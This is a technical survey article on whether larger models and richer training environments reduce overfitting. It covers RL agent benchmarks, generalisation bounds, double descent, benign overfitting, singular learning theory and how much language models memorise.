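# Do large models trained on complex environments overfit less? What generalisation theory and experiments say about environment richness

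## What overfitting means when a model learns from environments

A model overfits when it does well on the cases it learned from and much worse on other cases of the same kind. The idea comes from statistics, where the cases are data points. Researchers also train models by letting them act in environments such as video games, simulated households, web shops and code repositories, and these models can overfit to their environments. Whether larger models and richer environments reduce overfitting depends a good deal on what one measures.

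Space Invaders is a simple example. The player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, behind a row of shields, and shoots at descending aliens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents trained on the original Atari game for 200 million frames, using a version in which the shields had been shifted sideways by editing the game's memory. A DQN agent, whose neural network estimates the value of each possible action, scored 4,173 on the original screen, 1,314 with the shields one pixel to the right, and 475 with them three pixels to the right. People often fail to notice such a shift. When the same team had volunteers practise one of fifteen Atari games and then play a modified version, average human scores rose in thirteen of the games. IMPALA, an agent that combines a different training algorithm with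 a different network, dropped less than DQN, from 11,514 to 8,252 at three pixels.

### Scores, gaps and memorisation

Training performance is a model's average score on the cases it learned from, and test performance is its average score on cases it has never seen. The generalisation gap is the first minus the second. For an agent with policy π (its rule for choosing actions), Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it in effect as

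GenGap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, test levels),

where R is the expected total reward.

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent trained on a single hand-made level of a game modelled on The Legend of Zelda. The player fetches a key and leaves through a door while enemies roam a maze. The agent scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level and −0.45 on another level with the same maximum, so the formula gives a gap of 7.42. On the second level, the agent did worse than random button-pressing, which scores 0.17.

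The gap can mislead on its own. The random player scores 0.26 on the training level and 0.17 on the other, so its gap is only 0.09 even though it has learned nothing. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

The Zelda agent probably failed because of memorisation, which means storing information about particular training cases that does not help with others. Justesen and colleagues describe such agents as having learned certain action sequences instead of a general strategy. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2018) looked for memorisation inside a network. They built a variant of DQN whose internal reference points they could turn back into pictures. For Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures showed yellow blobs in many places on the board, which they tentatively interpreted as remembered player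 positions where a given move had worked well.

Storing training data does not in itself harm generalisation. Stored information counts as memorisation only if it is useless beyond the cases it came from. The nearest-neighbour method keeps its entire data set and answers each query by looking up the most similar stored case, so its training error is always zero. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that under mild conditions the method's predictions still eventually converge on the best possible ones.

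### The polynomial picture

Textbooks usually explain overfitting by fitting a polynomial to data points. A polynomial of degree J, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + … + w_J x^J, has J + 1 adjustable coefficients. With as many coefficients as points, it can pass through every point exactly, including the noise, and swing wildly between them.

*Underfitting vs. Overfitting*, a worked example in the documentation of the scikit-learn software library, fits polynomials of three degrees to 30 points from a cosine curve with a little noise added. In each of ten rounds, the polynomials are fitted to 27 points and tested on the remaining three, which are neighbours on the curve. The mean squared error, averaged over the rounds, is 0.41 for a straight line, which is too simple to follow the curve, 0.043 for degree 4 and 182 million for degree 15. The standard deviation of the degree-15 error is three times its mean,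 which is the ratio one gets when a single round contributes nearly all of the error. That round presumably withheld one end of the curve, so the polynomial had to extrapolate.

Many neural networks can fit every example in a data set of millions, and according to Dive into Deep Learning, making them even larger often narrows the gap between training and test error (in some cases after a stretch in which it widens, a pattern called double descent). This conflicts with the picture above, under which test error should fall and then climb as a model gains parameters, and a model with far more parameters than training examples should do very badly on new data.

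Even a high-degree polynomial can avoid overfitting if it is fitted differently. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses a polynomial of degree 150 and adds a penalty Σ γ^j w_j² to the fitting error, with γ greater than 1, so that the coefficients of higher powers of x are penalised more heavily. The resulting curve is simple when the data are simple and more complex when they are complicated, yet it can also fit pure noise. A model that can memorise noise may therefore still generalise. Much depends on which of the many solutions that fit equally well the training procedure tends to produce.

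### Environments, tasks and trajectories

A polynomial's training set is a list of points. An agent's is harder to pin down, because the agent produces part of it by acting. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define an environment as an executable set of rules,

E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y).

S is the set of possible states, A is the set of available actions, and T is the rule that gives the next state after an action. Ω turns the state into an observation from the set O, and the agent sees only that observation. Y is the set of feedback signals, such as a score, a failed software test or a notice that the game is over. In the Zelda game, T determines how enemies move and what a sword stroke does, while Ω draws the screen.

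A task is something to achieve under those rules. Zhang and colleagues write it as x = (g, c, ρ₀, v), where g is the goal, c the constraints, ρ₀ the starting conditions and v a verifier that checks for success. A trajectory, τ = ((o₁, a₁, y₁), (o₂, a₂, y₂), …), records the observation, action and feedback at each step of one attempt. Under these definitions, a new maze with the same enemies, controls and scoring is a new task in an old environment. Papers on games often use different terms. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, call each level an "environment instance".

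Two programs may look different to an engineer and identical to an agent, so Zhang and colleagues compare environments from the agent's side. They take a class Π of probing policies, run each one for H steps in both environments, and measure with some distance D how far apart the resulting distributions of records lie. The largest distance that any probe achieves is the behavioural difference:

d(E, E′; H, Π) = sup over π in Π of D( P(z₁…z_H | π, E), P(z₁…z_H | π, E′) ),

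where z_t stands for the triple (o_t, a_t, y_t). If d is zero, no probe in the class can tell the two apart. A faithful copy of the Zelda game in another programming language scores zero, whereas a copy with the left and right buttons swapped does not. The verdict is relative to the probes: games that diverge only after step 500 count as the same environment when H is 100. The starting conditions also have to match, since otherwise two mazes under identical rules would already differ in the first frame.

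The same vocabulary distinguishes three ways to give agents more to learn from. Trajectory scaling collects more or better attempts at the same tasks. Task scaling adds goals and starting conditions while the rules stay fixed, and environment scaling adds new sets of rules. These overlap in practice because a new environment brings new tasks and trajectories. Zhang and colleagues classify a method by its main product, and call it environment scaling only if that product is a reusable world with changed rules where agents can make repeated attempts.

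In their position paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need environment scaling to cope with changed rules. Part of their argument is true almost by definition, because training on more tasks in one environment maximises performance in that environment, which is generally a different target from average performance across many. But only experiments can show whether an agent trained on many environments will do well in a new one. Zhang and colleagues also grant that more tasks may be enough where the rules of deployment stay stable.

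### Three ways to learn

In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a reward, and training adjusts its weights to make the actions in high-reward trajectories more likely. The model's own behaviour generates its training data, so the data change as it improves. For language models, the reward often comes from a program that scores the attempt automatically, such as a test suite. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

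Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on recorded examples, which may come from a person or another model. It makes each recorded response more probable, even if the model would never have reached the situation that response was given in by itself.

A model learns in context when it uses examples, or a record of its own earlier attempts, from its input, without changing its weights. An agent that fails its first attempt in an unfamiliar environment may therefore succeed at its fifth, so a test result means little unless we know how much experience the agent had in its input.

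### Number, variation and complexity

People who call a training set "rich" may have in mind the number of environments, the variation between them or the complexity within each. Imagine ten locked doors in a text game. Every door has ten coloured buttons and opens when the agent presses the right two in the right order; the code differs from door to door. Pressing red and then blue opens one door and not the next, so by the behavioural measure these are distinct environments. Each of the three quantities can grow while the other two stay put:

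| | Doors | What differs between doors | What it takes to open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 10 | The colour code | 2 presses |
| Greater number | 80 | The colour code | 2 presses |
| Greater variation | 10 | The code, the controls (buttons, levers, typed commands) and the wording of the feedback | 2 actions |
| Greater complexity | 10 | The colour code | 8 presses, with no feedback until the last |

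An agent that has memorised the codes to eighty doors does no better at a new door than one that has memorised ten. Training on more doors helps only if it pushes the agent to learn a method of search.

An environment can be complex in several ways. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring complexity by the length of the shortest solution, the number of effective choices at each step and the delay before feedback arrives. They think lines of code indicate little more than engineering effort. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of language-model agents, distinguishes the richness of the information in a state from the complexity of the planning. Adding a page of description about the corridor around each door would increase the information without changing the planning.

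### Three kinds of test

The mildest test uses new instances from the same generator. A good example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program builds each level from a random seed (procedural generation), and the experimenter trains the agent on some levels and tests it on others. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) used CoinRun to show that agents overfit to small sets of levels and do best when trained on an unlimited supply. A harder test uses a held-out environment, where the rules themselves are new. Another test keeps most of the world the same but breaks a regularity that held throughout training, to find out whether the agent relied on it.

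Good performance on new instances of a training environment is weak evidence of good performance in held-out environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five text environments. The models generalised well within their training environment. After the 7-billion model trained on only the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, its score on the harder test tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The models generalised much less to other environments. Training in ALFWorld, a simulated household, raised the 3-billion model's score there from 13.2 to 91.8, but raised its average score in the other four by only 4.9 points. Training in BabyAI, a grid world, raised the 7-billion model's score there by 21.8 points but lowered its average score elsewhere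 by 3.2. Its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, a clear case of negative transfer, where training in one environment lowers performance in another. Eight of the ten trained models did improve on average outside their training environment, so transfer was usually positive but limited. These results come from small models, each trained in a single environment.

In the game CoinRun, an agent can pass the new-instance test and still fail when a regularity breaks. The coin in the standard game is always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then placed the coin at random. The agents still handled obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 100,000 training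 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and this small difference may only reflect that it was better at surviving.

The coin's position, the one feature that mattered, did not vary across the hundred thousand training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to cope with coins anywhere.

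In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that an agent can infer the ball's height from the paddle's position. Blüml and colleagues broke this pattern by freezing the opponent whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent, which should make the game easier. The score of an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, fell from 18 to −15.

Some failures are hard to classify. Justesen and colleagues also trained agents on generated levels of a Frogger-like game, raising the difficulty as the agents improved. These agents won 57% of unseen generated levels at the highest difficulty, but no games on five levels designed by people. Those five levels had the same rules, so they were not a held-out environment. One has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces, but that cannot explain the failures on the other four, which Justesen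 and colleagues could not fully explain. They describe the general danger as overfitting "on a higher level", to the generator's own distribution of levels.

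## Why models large enough to memorise their data can still generalise

A training procedure that chooses among a few candidate models is unlikely to overfit, because none of them is likely to match many cases by luck. Statistical learning theory makes this argument precise, but it does not easily explain large neural networks. Their training chooses among an enormous number of candidates, including some that merely store the data, yet the chosen model often generalises.

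### A guarantee from counting models

Suppose that a model scores between 0 and 1 on each case, and that the n training cases are independent draws from the same source as the test cases. Fix one model h before looking at the data. Write R̂(h) for its average score in training and R(h) for its expected score on a new case. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two lie far apart:

P( |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

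Training violates the condition that h is fixed in advance. The procedure picks a model because it did well on these particular cases, and it may have done so by luck. The remedy is to ask that the training scores be accurate for every candidate at once. With |H| candidates, the chance that at least one of them is off by t or more is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, 2|H| exp(−2nt²). Setting this sum equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives

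gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ whichever candidate the procedure picks. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.023.

A network's weights are stored with a finite number of bits, so its class of candidates is finite too. N weights of b bits each allow 2^(bN) networks, so ln|H| = bN ln 2. For an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights of 32 bits and 50,000 training pictures, ln|H| is about 36.6 million, and the bound allows a gap of 19 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The bound would fall below 1 only if the network used less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

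More refined versions replace ln|H| with a measure of capacity, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. They have the same problem, because a network's capacity grows with its number of weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the classical lesson as a norm requiring any procedure guaranteed to generalise well to choose from a simple class.

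### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained that classifier, a small version of the Inception network, on CIFAR-10. This data set consists of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The table gives their results, in per cent, without data augmentation or weight penalties.

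| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

Guessing scores 10% on this test. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger Inception network reproduced 95.2% of about a million random labels.

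Inception's gap is 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the architecture, pictures and training algorithm are the same. A guarantee that depends only on those three things has to cover both cases, so it can't give a bound below 90 points. Several standard tools therefore can't explain the smaller gap. One is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible way. Another is Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the best model in the class can match random labels and is near its maximum of 1 here. A third is uniform stability, which measures how far the outcome can shift when one training example changes, but doesn't depend on what the labels are.

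Explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, does not explain why these models generalise. Inception already generalised well without random cropping or a weight penalty, reaching 85.75% test accuracy. Adding both raised accuracy to 89.05%, a useful gain.

That experiment does not show what networks do with real data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also randomised only a fraction of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and test error rose steadily as that fraction grew. They evidently learned the remaining pattern and stored the exceptions. Linear regression is simple enough to show exactly how a model can store noise without ruining its other predictions.

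### The peak where parameters match data points

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the expected error of a regression with many weak features. In its example, the outcome is a weighted sum of 100 independent features plus noise. The squared weights add up to 1, the noise has variance 0.04, and there are 40 training examples. The statistician picks p of the 100 features at random and fits a linear model to them. If p is below 40, ordinary least squares has one solution. If p is above 40, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the statistician uses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent reaches the same solution if it starts from zero.

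The expected squared error on a new example is

(1.04 − p/100) × (1 + p/(39 − p)) for p ≤ 38, and

(p − 40)/100 + (1.04 − p/100) × (1 + 40/(p − 41)) for p ≥ 42.

| Features used | 0 | 20 | 30 | 38 | 39–41 | 42 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error | 1.04 | 1.72 | 3.21 | 25.7 | infinite | 25.4 | 3.04 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The factor 1.04 − p/100 is the effective noise, which is the true noise plus the effect of every feature left out of the model. When p is about 40, only one set of coefficients reproduces the training data, noise included, and those coefficients are often enormous. With more features, many sets fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest coefficients overall spreads the noise thinly across them. The term (p − 40)/100 is the error that the extra features add, because 40 examples determine the coefficients in only 40 of the p directions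 and the model therefore misses part of the signal.

This is an example of double descent, in which test error falls, climbs to a peak near the point where the model can just fit its data, and falls again. The first fall is missing here because a few random features are worse than none. The model with all 100 features beats every smaller one, but this depends on picking features at random. Belkin and colleagues show that if the statistician could add the most useful features first, the best model would have no more than 40.

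The peak also appears when the number of features stays fixed and the number of examples grows. With all 100 features in use, the same formula gives an error of 0.41 for 80 examples, 3.98 for 98 and 0.08 for 200. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) is about this effect. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, found double descent in linear regression, including when the inputs first pass through a random one-layer network. They also showed that choosing the best penalty on large coefficients removes double descent.

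Double descent may matter less in practice than its fame suggests. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in plots of language model performance against size, possibly because early stopping and similar practices suppress it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out that double descent does not imply that a larger model is always better.

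*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) helps explain where the peak comes from in neural networks. Cheng and Spiegel trained image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, first with a fifth of the labels randomised and then with all of them. At each width they compared a single network, trained in the usual way, with the average prediction of many networks. They obtained the many networks by adding noise to the training steps, so that the networks roughly sampled all the weight settings the data leave plausible. The single networks had a sharp peak in loss, but the average had no pronounced one. With fully random labels, the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of a tenth, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.303. Near the peak, the average scored 2.303 and the single networks 8.659. Both used the same class of models, so most of the extra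 loss near the peak seems to come from relying on one exact fit when the data barely determine it.

### When fitting noise is harmless

Fitting the noise in the regression example did not ruin the model's predictions, but it did harm them, since the error of 0.67 is far above the noise variance of 0.04. Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts almost as well as the best possible model. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens for the exact fit with the smallest coefficients.

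The answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is distributed over directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions, and define

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

Both count, in slightly different ways, how many directions of comparable strength remain after the k strongest. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k exceeds a constant multiple of n. Up to constants, noise of variance σ² adds

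σ² ( k*/n + n/R_{k*} )

to the prediction error. For this to be small there must be few strong directions compared with the number of examples, and very many weak ones. The total variance must also be modest, with r₀ much smaller than n, or the fit will lose the signal.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, five features of variance 1 and 100,000 features of variance 0.00001. Then r₀ is 6, k* is 5 and R₅ is 100,000, so the noise adds only about 0.015σ² to the prediction error. The exact fit spreads the noise across the coefficients of the weak features, and a new example varies so little in those directions that the errors hardly affect its prediction. With 100 equally strong features and 40 examples, r₀ is 2.5 times n, but there are no weak directions to absorb the noise.

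Having more parameters than examples is thus necessary in this setting but far from sufficient. The result also depends on its assumptions. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to other ways of choosing among exact fits, and shows that whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

### Short descriptions

In both regression results, the outcome depends on which exact fit the procedure selects. A small change to the counting argument takes this into account for models in general. Wilson gives the proof. Instead of treating all candidates alike, assign each model h a share P(h) of the permitted failure probability δ. The shares may be as unequal as one likes, provided that they add up to no more than 1 and that nobody adjusts them after seeing the data. Choose a separate tolerance t(h) for each model so that exp(−2n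 t(h)²) = P(h)δ. The failure probabilities then sum to at most δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ every model's gap satisfies

gap(h) ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

(The 2 inside the earlier logarithm is gone because this version limits only how much worse a model does on new cases, not how much better.) Giving every model an equal share brings back the old bound. A more useful choice is P(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)), where ℓ(h) is the length in bits of the model's description in a code fixed in advance. The penalty ln(1/P(h)) is then ℓ(h) ln 2, so it depends on the size of the compressed model instead of the size of the class. A network with billions of weights has a small penalty if its trained weights compress to a small file.

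This bound is consistent with the random-label experiment. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces them all from the pictures cannot, on average, have a shorter description than that. The bound on its gap between training and test error is therefore at least 1.07. Since the gap cannot exceed 1, this guarantees nothing, as it should when the labels are random. A network that has learned the true labels may have a much shorter description. Wilson cites a bound of this kind by Lotfi and colleagues, which holds with 95% confidence and limits the test error on CIFAR-10 to 16.6% for a network with millions of weights.

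PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from a single model to a distribution Q over models. The penalty becomes the divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q departs from P, the shares set in advance. If many neighbouring weight settings do equally well, Q can spread over all of them, and the penalty then doesn't include the bits needed to single one out.

The bounds are tighter for models with short descriptions, but they don't explain why training should find such models. Wilson's explanation is that simple solutions occupy more of the space of possible weights. As a network grows, the settings that fit the data and tolerate small changes to the weights increasingly outnumber the fragile ones, so training is more likely to find them. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained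 by the usual gradient method. He also cites evidence that the data constrain the weights in fewer directions in larger trained networks. He regards it as an open question why size should strengthen the preference for simplicity. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reverses the explanation, treating the bias towards simple functions as the basic fact and the large volume as its consequence. One of its reasons is that "generalising well" cannot be a property of a training set alone, since it depends on what the test is.

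### Is deep learning special?

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues presented their results as a reason to rethink generalisation. Wilson disagrees, because other models behave the same way. His penalised polynomial of degree 150 can also fit noise and still generalise. A Gaussian process, a classical method that puts a probability distribution over smooth functions, reproduces the experiment with partly randomised CIFAR-10 labels. Double descent occurs in linear models, and physicists described it as early as 1989. The bounds that explain these results are also decades old. On his view, researchers were surprised because they had learned to prevent overfitting by restricting the class of models, when a mild preference for some models within a very large class works as well or better. He does think that neural networks stand out in other ways, such as learning their own features and how widely they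 can learn in context.

The random-label results seem less mysterious than they first appeared, but it is more doubtful whether simplicity explains good generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, whereas newer accounts rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training returns, and that no comparable theorem exists for individual models. Put so broadly, the objection is hard to reconcile with the weighted bound, a theorem that does involve descriptions of individual models. But the bound holds for any code, even one that gives its shortest codewords to the most convoluted models, because its protection comes from fixing the code in advance. Networks trained on photographs or text turn out to have short descriptions in ordinary codes, but this is a fact about those networks and the world,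 which the theorem does not explain.

### A bound for language models

Language models need a modified bound, because the words of a text are not independent and the usual loss has no upper limit. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derive one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (word or word fragment) that actually came next, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. For a model with N weights rounded to b bits each, D training tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, their bound has the form

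expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap,

where C is approximately (N/D) b ln 2.

C is the size of the stored model divided by the number of training tokens, so it depends on the number of parameters per token, N/D. When developers split a computing budget most efficiently between model size and data, N/D stays near 1/20 whatever the budget. At 3 bits per weight, C is then about 1/9. The first penalty is C times ln V, the loss of a model that guesses at random, which is about 11 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000. This penalty is 1.2 nats, the largest of the four.

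Σ, the loss variation, measures how widely the losses on individual tokens scatter around the values expected from the model's own probabilities. The less they scatter, the more precisely the training average estimates the true one. In Finzi and colleagues' worked example, Σ is about 0.1 and the term adds 0.03 nats. In the models they measured, Σ fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N towards a floor of 0.27, at which the term would still add less than a tenth of a nat.

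The term √(2C), here 0.47 nats, accounts for mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions, which limits the loss on any single token. The quantisation gap, about 0.1 nats, is the extra training loss from rounding the weights to b bits. It shrinks as models grow, which suggests that larger models need less precision per weight.

The penalties add 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2, for a total of 3.8. Random guessing would give 11, so the bound is informative, though loose. Finzi and colleagues evaluated it on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and public training text. They left out the largest model because rounding its weights degraded it too much. The bound improved steadily with model size, but the two biggest penalties depend only on C, which does not change at a fixed number of bits. The part of the guaranteed gap that shrinks with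 size is therefore only a fraction of a nat.

A second argument implies that C itself shrinks. Suppose you send the training text to someone who starts with an identical untrained model. Each token takes as many nats to send as the current model's loss on it, and after each token both sides take the same training step. At the end the receiver has both the text and the trained model. Subtracting the nats needed to send the text with the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the model itself, which is the area between the falling loss curve and its final level. For Pythia this estimate grew roughly as the square root of N. A hundredfold increase in both weights and data would therefore increase the information in the model only about tenfold, and the amount per training token would fall by a factor of ten. At Pythia's sizes this method gives a weaker bound than rounding does,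 but it should give the stronger one above around 20 to 30 billion weights.

So larger language models provably overfit less in one sense, provided that the training data grow along with the model. The guarantee covers next tokens newly drawn from the same source as the training data, but only in contexts that occurred in training. It does not show how much text a model has stored, which researchers measure separately.

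### Counting redundant weights

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers a rival account of what makes a trained network simple. It starts from the observation that different weights can produce exactly the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best achievable. As ε shrinks, this volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1).

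The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. In a model without redundancy, λ is half the number of weights. For example, if a model has two weights and an excess loss of w₁² + w₂², the good region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the excess loss is instead (w₁w₂)², the good region is a cross along both axes and its area shrinks roughly like √ε, so λ is ½, the same as for a model with one weight and no redundancy.

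Wilson's measure of simplicity counts the directions in which the loss curves sharply upward. At the centre of the cross the curvature is zero in every direction, so this measure counts no weights where the learning coefficient counts one. In both accounts, though, compressibility is what matters. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove that, when the model class contains the true distribution, a suitable code can describe a model together with n data points with an excess length of λ ln n, to leading order. They also estimated λ for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and compressed the same models. Models with larger estimates were harder to compress, and when the compression consisted of rounding the weights, the relation was close to linear over much of training.

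The theory also implies that if two regions of weight space fit n cases about equally well, Bayesian learning favours the one with the smaller λ, by (λ_a − λ_b) ln n on a logarithmic scale. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this to grokking, in which a network first fits its training set and only much later begins to generalise. The region that memorises the data would have a larger λ than the region that encodes a general rule.

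The theory is weakest in its connection to networks as people actually train them. The theorems describe Bayesian learning, which averages over all plausible weights, and Cheng and Spiegel found that such an average can differ from an ordinary trained network by more than 6 nats near the double-descent peak. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that earlier work had linked the local version of the coefficient, which researchers estimate in practice, to generalisation only by experiment. The high correlation between λ and compressibility in Pythia supports λ as a measure of complexity, but it is not yet evidence that λ predicts test performance.

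### The same-source assumption

All the guarantees above assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. It is reasonable enough for photographs from one collection. For an agent, it means assuming that the generator of its environments will not change.

The assumption that training and test levels come from the same source excludes cases like the CoinRun agents that ran to the right-hand end of the level. Suppose that an agent's rule is "avoid obstacles and go right", that the rule has a short description, and that it succeeds on 100,000 training levels. The weighted bound then guarantees good results on further levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It doesn't apply once the coin moves, because R(h) is the expected score on levels from the training source. Training on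 more levels of the old kind would tighten the bound, but it still wouldn't cover levels with the coin elsewhere. A preference for short descriptions doesn't help either, because "go right" is plausibly shorter than "find the coin and go to it", and the longer rule does no better on the training levels.

The same difficulty arises with new rules. If an agent practises only in one web shop, n is the number of tasks it practises there, but a bound on its performance in unfamiliar environments would have to use the number of environments instead.

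## How much language models memorise, and how tests tell memory from generalisation

Large language models can recite passages from their training text. Larger models can recite more, and they also predict unfamiliar text better. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), gave models the beginning of a training passage and checked whether they continued it word for word. The share of passages completed rose with model size, the number of copies of the passage in the training data and the length of the prompt. Tirumala and colleagues, in *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), followed models through training and found that larger ones memorised more of the text before they began to overfit.

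The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives some reasons why memorisation and generalisation can go together. Patterns shared by many examples produce frequent, consistent weight updates, so a network tends to learn them before the peculiarities of single examples. Memorising exceptions can also protect a general rule, because a model that has memorised the oddities of penguins does not have to distort what it has learned about other birds.

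### Stored bits and learned structure

Exact recitation is a poor measure of memorisation. A model that can add will complete a sum it has never seen. Recitation also misses passages that a model has stored only in part. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation by compression instead. A model that gives a passage x the probability p(x) can encode it in −log₂ p(x) bits, so a passage that the model has stored has a short code. But a passage may also have a short code because the model knows English. To take out that part, they compare the trained model with a reference model that approximates the source of the text:

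memorised bits = max( 0, log₂ [ p_model(x) / p_ref(x) ] ).

If the reference encodes a sentence in 100 bits and the trained model encodes it in 70, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it. If the trained model takes 110 bits, it has memorised none. Any saving the reference also achieves counts as generalisation, so the result depends on the choice of reference. For web text, Morris and colleagues used a large model of the same family, trained on much more of the same data.

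To measure the most a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style networks on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, so it carried 11 bits and a sequence carried 704. No rule helps predict the next token, so any reduction in the bits needed to encode a sequence must come from memory. The networks stored small data sets completely. On larger sets, the total stored stopped growing at a ceiling nearly proportional to the number of weights. Across sixteen network shapes, the ceiling averaged 3.51 bits per weight at 16-bit precision, ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. The largest of these networks, with 6.86 million weights, could hold about 25 million bits, or some 35,700 sequences. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so the networks hardly used the additional bits for storage. These figures are lower bounds,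 since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Morris and colleagues use 3.6 bits per weight as a round figure.

They then repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated web text. For a given amount of text, larger models memorised more of it. Performance on unseen text got worse as the training set grew towards the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the set exceeded that capacity. This is the same double descent as in the regression with a fixed number of features and a growing number of examples, except that the data and the model's capacity are both measured in bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, and so begins to generalise.

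The text experiment also shows that a model can correctly complete a training sequence without having memorised it. Models trained on very little text could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. With more training text, the rate fell and levelled off above zero, at nearly the rate for unseen sequences, so the remaining completions were successful predictions.

### Ten billion tokens out of fifteen trillion

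The smaller version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. If a model with good general knowledge of language but no memory of this text would need 2.9 bits per token to encode it (a loss of 2 nats), then this version of Llama 3 could memorise only about 10 billion tokens exactly, or 0.07% of the total, even if it stored nothing else.

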